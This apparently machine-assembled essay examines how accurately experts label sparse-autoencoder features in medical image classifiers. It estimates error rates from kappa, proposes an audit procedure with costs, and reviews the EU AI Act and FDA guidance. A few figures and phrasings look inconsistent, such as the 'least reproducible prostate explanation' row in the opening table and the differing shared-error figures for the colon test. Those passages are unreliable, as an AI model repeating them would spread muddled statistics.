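The table below applies the formula to kappas from earlier cases and one new figure. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, three pathologists judged whether stained breast tumours were positive for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that helps determine treatment.

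| Judgment | Kappa | Implied error |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor positive or negative | 0.92 | 2% |
| Widespread TAF (tumour among fat) or less | 0.69 | 8% |
| Individual prostate glands present or absent | 0.61 | 11% |
| Poorly formed prostate glands present or absent | 0.50 | 15% |
| Rectal nodule a lymph node or something else | 0.38 | 19% |
| Least reproducible prostate explanation present or absent | 0.15 | 31% |

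### When the assumptions fail

Each assumption can fail, and we can predict whether the formula's error rate will then be too high or too low. With a kappa of 0.50, the formula gives an error rate of 15%. The next table shows the correct rate when one assumption fails and the others hold.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Error rate at kappa 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is present in half the cases | Experts report it in 10% of cases | 5% |
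| Both experts are equally accurate | One is wrong 5% of the time and the other 22% | 14% on average |
| Misses and false alarms are equally likely | Experts miss a third of the findings but raise no false alarms | 17% |
| Errors are independent | Both experts are wrong on the same 10% of cases | 25% |

The experts' error rate for a rare finding is 5%, but about 44% of their reports of "present" are wrong. The overall rate is low because most of their correct answers are "absent". An auditor who looks up the features labelled "cribriform glands" relies on the reports of "present", so the 44% matters more to them than the 5%.

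Shared errors matter most, because they raise the error rate without causing any disagreement. In the colon cancer patch test, half of the patches came from the cluster, as the formula assumes, and the two pathologists agreed on 93.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, that agreement would imply an error rate of 3.4%. They were wrong on 11% of the patches on average, because they made most of their mistakes on the same patches. This is only one pair of experts and one cluster, but none of the other cases allows the same comparison.

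The GleasonXAI readers had all seen the same earlier Gleason score, so they probably shared errors too. Their implied error rates of 11% and 15% are therefore likely too low.

Language models show the same gap between agreement and accuracy. Bouchacourt and Brison had three models predict when features would be active, using either MedGemma's written descriptions or lists of distinctive words. The two kinds of label were equally accurate on the original collection of texts when MedGemma made the predictions. Yet the three models agreed with each other more when using the descriptions (correlations of 0.49 to 0.83) than when using the word lists (0.42 to 0.71).

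### Do error rates from diagnosis carry over to features?

Most of these kappas come from diagnosis, so they help estimate the error rate of feature labels only if experts do about as well on both tasks. The closest to a direct test is *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, in which the same four pathologists sorted real and generated images into the same nine tissue classes.

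With more than two possible answers, the formula needs a small change. If there are k equally common answers and experts spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong ones, then:

e = (1 − √kappa) × (k − 1) / k

The pathologists' kappas imply error rates of 12% on real patches (kappa 0.75), 21% on activation atlases (0.58) and 39% on class visualisations (0.31). The true rates may be higher, because pathologists who confuse the same two tissues will sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

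The pathologists' error rate was about three times as high on images generated to show what a model associates with a class as on real tissue. Most feature labellers look at real patches, so their error rate should be below 39%. But they also have to work out what the patches have in common, which the pathologists in this test did not have to do.

There are three main reasons to expect experts to do worse on features than on diagnosis.

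- **Experts have no training in the category.** In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings, kappa was 0.50 among second-year residents and 0.735 among fully trained radiologists, which implies error rates of 15% and 7%. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the groups didn't necessarily read the same images. But even the residents had studied the findings they were looking for, while nobody has studied feature 12,407.
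- **The examples are selected.** They can look more alike than the rest of what activates the feature, as the central patches of the colon cancer cluster did. Kim and colleagues argue that many clinically meaningful features are easier to understand by comparing images, and a panel of top-activating examples contains nothing to compare them with.
- **Experts get no feedback.** A pathologist may learn of a wrong diagnosis from a further stain or a later operation. Someone who mislabels a feature usually never finds out.

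One reason to expect better results from feature labelling is that a labeller sees several examples of each feature, whereas a diagnosis may depend on one slide. If an expert misreads each patch 20% of the time, independently, they will misread a majority of nine patches only 2% of the time. But the patches are shown together because the model treats them as similar, so an expert who mistakes one small tumour cell for a lymphocyte may make the same mistake in all nine.

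The other advantage is that a team can check a label against recorded activations. This can expose a wrong label, although it doesn't make the expert's first answer more accurate. The team can also use the results to train experts. The five people in the colon cancer test had practised with the algorithm's answers, and they were wrong on only 4.5% to 13% of patches.

Names can also be more stable than individual features when a team retrains its SAE. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their naming procedure, including with separately trained SAEs, and the maps for five of the six named growth patterns stayed about as accurate. Each map combines all the features that share a name, so this doesn't mean any particular feature reappeared.

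Labels that nobody checks seem likely to have a higher error rate than the labels in these cases. Seeing more examples mainly prevents occasional slips, but selected examples and a lack of training can mislead every expert in the same way, so agreement between experts won't reveal the mistake.

### No direct measure for free-text names

No published study seems to report how often experts independently give the same feature the same free-text name. Several come close.

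Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021), in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, sorted patches of breast cancer into 25 clusters of similar images. Five pathologists each looked at ten patches from every cluster, all from different patients, and described the cluster in their own words without knowing what the researchers' models had predicted for the patches. This design is almost exactly right for measuring agreement between experts, but the researchers wanted to relate the clusters to the predictions, and their statistical methods don't include a measure of agreement. Someone could still estimate how often experts choose matching names by comparing the 125 descriptions.

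In *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns*, Liu, Polack and colleagues (2025) had two pathologists and a researcher independently describe 47 clusters of colon tissue, using 32 patches from each. The patches were chosen at random to avoid favouring unusually typical examples. All three concluded that patches within a cluster generally looked alike, but the study includes no numerical measure of this consensus.

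The same researcher then took a test. In each trial, they saw three groups of five patches, two groups from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd group. Over 50 trials per cluster, the researcher was right 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So a person who had already studied the clusters could tell them apart well, but the test didn't require them to name any.

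The hand-written labels that McCann reanalysed can't provide the missing figure either. They average about three words, and only one expert labelled each feature, so there is no second label to compare.

There is more evidence on laypeople. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) had three online workers describe each unit of an image model from its top-activating images, and measured their agreement with a text-similarity score. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) found that the three descriptions often didn't match. Labelling every unit "depictions" scored better against them than any of the automatic labelling methods did, probably because such a vague word is slightly similar to almost any description of a picture.

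The workers spent about 30 seconds on each unit and earned eight cents, so experts would probably do better. But a text-similarity score can't be converted into an error rate. A more useful study would have someone judge whether each pair of names means the same thing. If wrong names never match each other, then:

e = 1 − √(share of pairs that match)

Two experts who give the same name to 80% of features would each be wrong about 11% of the time, and two who give the same name to 50% would each be wrong about 29% of the time. The true rate is higher if the experts choose the same wrong name, such as "lymphocytes" for any cluster of dark nuclei, and lower if two different names are both correct.

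Judging a ready-made explanation is easier than naming a feature, so results from the first task don't show how well experts do the second. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers judged whether explanations of 40 language-model features were plausible, and each agreed with the system's own score on 37 or 38 of them. The researchers and the system may all have been right, but people and models might also both rate a convincing explanation as plausible when it is wrong.

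### Estimates for three situations

The estimates below are based on kappas in earlier cases. The last column also includes an assumed 5% to 10% of cases in which all experts are wrong together, because both pathologists in the colon cancer test were wrong on the same 8% of patches. The lower end of each range uses the higher kappa and 5%, and the upper end uses the lower kappa and 10%.

| Situation | Kappa | Error if all errors are independent | Estimated error with shared errors |
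|---|---|---|---|
| A trained expert applies a crisp definition | 0.77 to 0.92 | 2% to 6% | 7% to 16% |
| An expert uses an established but subtle category | 0.38 to 0.62 | 11% to 19% | 16% to 30% |
| An expert names a feature freely | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps 25% to 50% |

The kappas for crisp definitions come from the oestrogen receptor and from SARIFA, the rule that a tumour must touch fat directly. The allowance for shared errors may be too large in these cases, because a good definition should prevent some of those errors.

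A clearly defined label can also be the wrong one for a feature, as the SARIFA rule was for the colon cancer cluster. The first range covers only mistakes about whether the named thing is present, so an auditor must allow separately for the chance that the label describes the feature badly.

The kappas for subtle categories come from rectal nodules and from specialists judging cribriform glands, but other studies give similar figures. The pathologists who reached 0.92 on the oestrogen receptor reached only 0.58 on the grade of the same breast tumours. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade DCIS but only moderate agreement on atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia. If "moderate" has its usual meaning of 0.41 to 0.60, the implied error is 11% to 18% before allowing for mistakes the raters share.

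Routine diagnostic work contains more easy cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a hospital review in which the reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 403 of 4,950 breast biopsies, or about 8%. If they knew the original diagnosis, independent reviewers would probably have disagreed more often. The figure is also a poor guide to the error rate for feature labels, because nobody knows what share of a model's features are easy to label.

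The range for free names rests on the least evidence and is closer to a guess than a calculation. A name counts as wrong here if it describes something other than what activates the feature, so a vague but true name isn't an error. The lower end comes from Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate features, where 25 of 89 names (28%) belonged to features that matched another growth pattern better. Those names came from a fixed list of six, and an expert with no list could choose from many more wrong names. The upper end allows for shared mistakes and for features with no single meaning, which an expert may still name confidently.

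The error rate could be much lower than 25% for features that are easy to describe. The averaged answers of the doctors who worked with Bouchacourt and Brison were wrong for only three of 30 passages, but the features they judged came from the 60 that scored best in an automated test. A team that labels a random sample of its features should therefore expect to do worse than the doctors did.

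## An audit procedure that allows for wrong labels

An auditor who expects a quarter or more of free-text names to be wrong can still use them if the audit catches the errors that matter and allows for the rest. The steps below draw on the earlier cases. No published audit seems to have used all of them together, so nobody knows how much they would lower the error rate.

### The steps in order

1. Fix a vocabulary that includes "unclear". All the experts should get the same list of terms, with a definition and an example image for each, because two people who see the same thing may otherwise describe it differently. The terms should be only as fine as the audit requires, since agreement falls as descriptions get finer. Without an "unclear" option, experts have to name features that have no single meaning. Some automatic systems have a similar rule. The instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026)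 tell a language model to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of vague labels such as "things" or "important words". The form should also have a free-text box for patterns that nobody put on the list.

2. Train the experts on examples. They should label some practice features and then see where each feature was really active. Feedback can show an expert that a feature responds to dark nuclei of any kind, not only to lymphocytes.

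3. Mix in control panels and repeated items without marking them. Panels of unrelated patches show how often an expert finds a meaning where there is none. If an expert rejects all of 50 such panels, the rate at which they accept them is probably below 6%. Repeats show how steady an expert is. Someone who gives the same yes-or-no answer 82% of the time is wrong about 10% of the time, if their slips are independent.

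4. Collect independent labels before showing any suggestion. At least two experts should label each feature without seeing an automatic label or each other's answers, because a suggestion can raise agreement without raising accuracy. The team can show the automatic label afterwards and record any change separately. It also helps to give each expert different patches, drawn from the whole range of activity, so that the same unrepresentative examples don't mislead everyone.

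5. Test each label on unseen inputs. Someone who didn't write the label should use it to predict where the feature is active, and the team can check the answers against recorded activations.

6. Intervene on the feature where possible. Switching it off shows whether the model uses it, and switching off random features that are active equally often provides a comparison. If someone can edit the named thing in or out of an image, that tests the name as well.

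7. Adjudicate only the disagreements that matter. An auditor who is looking for artefacts can ignore a split between two kinds of tumour gland. The experts should also review a few labels they agreed on, because they may have made the same mistake.

8. Record the spread of answers. "Two said folds, one said unclear" is more useful than "folds", because another auditor may need a stricter or looser standard.

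9. Relabel after retraining. Each label should carry the version of the SAE it belongs to. After retraining, the team can match old features to new ones by direction, test the labels of those that match and label the rest again. After a change of scanner or stain, repeating the prediction test may be enough.

The prediction test needs carefully chosen inputs. If a feature is active on one patch in a thousand, 100 random patches have a 90% chance of containing no active patch. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore mixes strongly activating texts with random ones. A later study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), uses 50 texts spread over ten levels of activity and 50 on which the feature is inactive. That design is better for an audit, because a label that fits a feature's strongest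 activity can be wrong at ordinary levels.

The inactive inputs should resemble the active ones. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature if its label is right, and 12 similar texts that should not. The agent then runs all 24 through the model and revises the label if the predictions fail. If several different labels fit about equally well, it reports them all and marks the feature as having several meanings. Pathologists can't create new tissue, but a team can search an archive for patches that look alike except for the named structure.

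### One audit of 1,000 features

Suppose 50 of a tumour classifier's 1,000 features depend on something unsafe, meaning something the classifier should ignore, such as tissue folds or ink. An auditor wants to know which ones. Each expert has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the experts' errors are independent.

One expert correctly flags 0.9 × 50 = 45 of the unsafe features and wrongly flags 0.1 × 950 = 95 of the safe ones. About two-thirds of these 140 flags are wrong.

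With three experts, the auditor has to decide how many must flag a feature for it to count as unsafe. The probability of at least two flags is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 for an unsafe feature and 0.028 for a safe one.

| Rule | Features flagged | Unsafe features found | Unsafe features missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 140 | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| All three experts | 37 | 36 | 14 | 1 |
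| At least two of three | 75 | 49 | 1.4 | 27 |
| Any of three | 307 | 50 | 0.05 | 257 |

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm wastes one hour on further tests, and each miss does as much harm as M wasted hours. The total harm is then equivalent to about 27 + 1.4M wasted hours if two experts must agree, and 257 + 0.05M if one flag is enough. These totals are equal when M is 171, so an auditor should follow up every flag only if a missed feature is at least 171 times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring all three experts to agree is best only if a miss does no more harm than about two false alarms.

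A ratio as high as 171 could be reasonable for a cancer classifier. If a program can switch off a feature and measure the effect in a minute, a false alarm wastes very little time, and an auditor would do well to test all 307 features.

The two-of-three rule doesn't require three full sets of labels. Two experts can label every feature, and a third can label only those they disagree on. The first two will disagree on 18% of features (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the team needs 2,180 labels instead of 3,000 and gets the same result.

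In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand that 50 features are unsafe. The auditor can estimate the number from one expert's flags:

share unsafe = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

With 140 flags, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, or 50 features. But if the expert's false alarm rate were 13% instead of 10%, the same 140 flags would imply only 13 unsafe features. Measuring a 10% false alarm rate to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 features known to be safe. Few teams will have that many, so most should give a wide range for the number of unsafe features.

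### When all three experts make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that experts err independently, but the colon cancer patch test suggests that they often don't. The next table keeps each expert's accuracy at 90% but varies how many errors the experts share. In the middle column, all three experts are wrong together on 5% of features, which is half of each expert's errors.

| Rule | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
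|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 5 missed, 95 false alarms | 5 missed, 95 false alarms | 5 missed, 95 false alarms |
| At least two of three | 1.4 missed, 27 false alarms | 2.9 missed, 55 false alarms | 5 missed, 95 false alarms |
| Any of three | 0.05 missed, 257 false alarms | 2.5 missed, 183 false alarms | 5 missed, 95 false alarms |

If half the errors are shared, following up every flag prevents only 0.4 more misses than the two-of-three rule but causes 128 more false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 342 times as bad as a false alarm, twice the earlier figure. If all errors are shared, every rule gives the same result as hiring one expert instead of three.

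Shared errors also make an audit look safer than it is. An auditor who assumed errors were independent would estimate that following up every flag had about a 5% chance of missing any unsafe features. In the middle column, following up every flag misses two or three on average.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged features wouldn't help much either. About 770 features remain unflagged in that case, and a random sample of 100 would have roughly a 30% chance of including any of the missed features.

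A better check is to switch off every feature that tests have confirmed responds to folds, then see whether folds still affect the classifier's predictions. If they do, either the experts missed a feature that responds to folds, or the SAE has no feature for the remaining effect. This check works only for influences the auditor already suspects. To look for others, the auditor can re-examine the unflagged features that affect predictions most.

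### What it costs

Labelling 1,000 features once takes an expert about 33 hours at two minutes each. The full procedure takes about four times as long. The times below are assumptions, and a pilot on 20 features would quickly give better estimates.

| Task | Expert minutes per feature |
|---|---|
| Two experts label the feature, at two minutes each | 4 |
| Both label one control or repeat for every five features | 0.8 |
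| Another expert predicts activity on 24 patches, at five seconds each | 2 |
| Two experts discuss one feature in five for three minutes | 1.2 |
| Total | 8 |

That comes to 133 hours for 1,000 features, and more than 1,300 hours for the roughly 10,000 features in Kim and colleagues' SAE that are active often enough to matter.

Automatic labels are far cheaper than expert labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, $5 for writing the labels and $45 for scoring them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report about $6 per 1,000 features, or less than $125 with the most capable models. An expert who charges $150 an hour and spends eight minutes on each feature would cost $20,000 for 1,000 features.

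Automatically generated labels may also be improving, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests, a revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the agent revised each label up to four times. With four revisions, if all five versions were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The detailed examples are more persuasive. In one, the original label linked a feature to technology and troubleshooting, while the revised label linked it to informal French.

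### Which features to label

Most audits don't have enough expert time to label every feature, so experts should start with the features that most affect the classifier's predictions. A wrong label on a feature that hardly affects the predictions does little harm. A program can find the features with the largest effect by switching off each one in turn, which takes no expert time.

Influential features may also be easier to label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), human raters scored how interpretable a language model's features were, from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8. Features chosen because they contributed to a particular behaviour averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of raters influenced the results. The raters judged only how clear the features seemed, so these scores can't be converted into error rates. But they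 are a good reason not to assume that labels are equally accurate for influential and random features.

The team therefore also needs a random sample of the other features. If 25% of the labels in a sample of 200 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 31%. With a sample of 50, it would run from about 13% to 37%.

Some features are too rare to test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a large SAE in which about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of text, and 15% were never active. With text closer to the model's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. A team should therefore look for examples in data similar to the model's training data before deciding that a feature is too rare to test. If there are still too few examples, recording the feature as "untested" is more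 honest than giving it a label based on three patches.

### When spot checks are enough

Automatic labels with expert spot checks are enough when a wrong label does little harm and someone will notice it. A researcher who searches 16,000 features for anything related to pneumonia can look at the results and ignore the irrelevant ones. Spot checks may also be enough for a first pass in an audit, if every feature that later supports a conclusion goes through the full procedure.

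An expert's errors limit what a spot check can show, even if the expert names each feature before seeing the automatic label. Suppose 60 automatic labels are all correct, and the expert wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels. The expert will reject about six, and the team may conclude that a tenth of its labels are wrong. Prediction tests on the rejected labels would help show which of them, if any, are wrong.

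Spot checks are a poor way to find something rare and dangerous. A random sample of 60 from the 1,000 features in the worked audit would contain, on average, only three of the 50 unsafe ones. Even if the sample shows that most labels are good, the classifier may still be unsafe.

### Would experts do better to test the model's behaviour?

Experts could test the model's predictions instead of labelling its features. A classifier's predictions affect patients, and researchers can compare them with what a later operation finds or with survival. A feature label adds another judgment that may be wrong, and the feature may disappear after retraining. In the 133 hours it takes to label 1,000 features, experts could diagnose about 4,000 test cases at two minutes each, including rare cancers and slides from new hospitals.

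This objection is right when someone already suspects the problem. If a team worries about tissue folds, it should collect tumours with and without folds and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. It doesn't need to know which feature responds to folds, and no set of labels could replace the test.

But a behavioural test can reveal a problem only if the test cases vary in the relevant way. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. If the melanomas in both the training and test data have rulers beside them, a classifier can learn to detect rulers and still score well. The FDA warns that such a problem may be particularly difficult to identify.

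Testing at other hospitals catches some of these problems, and the draft suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But this testing won't help if doctors at all three sites put rulers beside suspicious moles. A dermatologist who examines the images that activate the classifier's most influential features might notice the rulers at once. The team could then photograph harmless moles with rulers and measure the effect.

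Used this way, labels help auditors choose which behavioural tests to run, and a wrong label wastes only one test. That is also when it makes sense to follow up a flag from any single expert. A sensible audit would first test for known risks, then have experts label the most influential features to find risks that nobody had thought of. It would then test what the labels suggest, because stopping at the labels is a poor use of the experts' time.

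### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act and the FDA's guidance deal with related problems, but none of the three texts below sets requirements for labels of internal features.

| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | FDA draft guidance, 2025 | FDA guidance, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding once it applies | Draft recommendations | Final recommendations |
| Whose judgment it covers | People who oversee a system in use | Clinicians who set the reference standard | Clinicians who read images with a device's help |
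| Independent judgments | Only for biometric identification | Recommended | Part of the usual design |
| Disagreement between experts | No requirement | Measure and report it | Include it in confidence intervals |

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If a hospital's software explained a diagnosis with feature labels, the labels could count as part of such a tool, and wrong labels would make correct interpretation harder. But the article sets no standard for the labels' accuracy, and it covers oversight while a system is in use, whereas experts usually label features before that.

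*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the consequences of naming this bias in law. The Act requires providers of AI systems to enable awareness of the bias, and the paper finds that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Awareness may also achieve little, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

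For biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This resembles the independent first labels in the procedure above, but no similar rule covers medical AI.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices, as Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* explains. Companies also lack most of the technical standards they need to comply. The European Parliament's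 *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, as Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes. Parliament and the member states decided against this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The wider revision of the device rules is still pending, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote on it in December.

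The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, is closer to what a labelling team needs. It recommends having several clinicians read many cases with and without the software, which shows whether its suggestions help or mislead them. The confidence intervals should allow for differences between readers and between cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty about the right answers. The guidance also warns that adding diseased cases to a test will probably change how the readers perform. Feature tests have the same problem when half the patches are active.

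The 2025 draft covers AI-enabled devices more broadly. If clinicians supply the reference standard, the FDA wants to know:

- how many there were and what qualifications they had
- what information and instructions they received
- whether they could see each other's answers
- how much they disagreed with each other or with their own earlier answers
- how the company settled disagreements
- how uncertain the resulting standard is.

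The draft also recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions and asks for a plan to deal with incorrect annotations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The draft defines a reference standard as the best available truth about a patient, case or record, which doesn't cover feature labels. Under this part of the guidance, a company could therefore support a safety claim with feature labels from a single pathologist without having to report how reliable those labels are. Auditors can ask the same six questions about feature labels without waiting for a rule.
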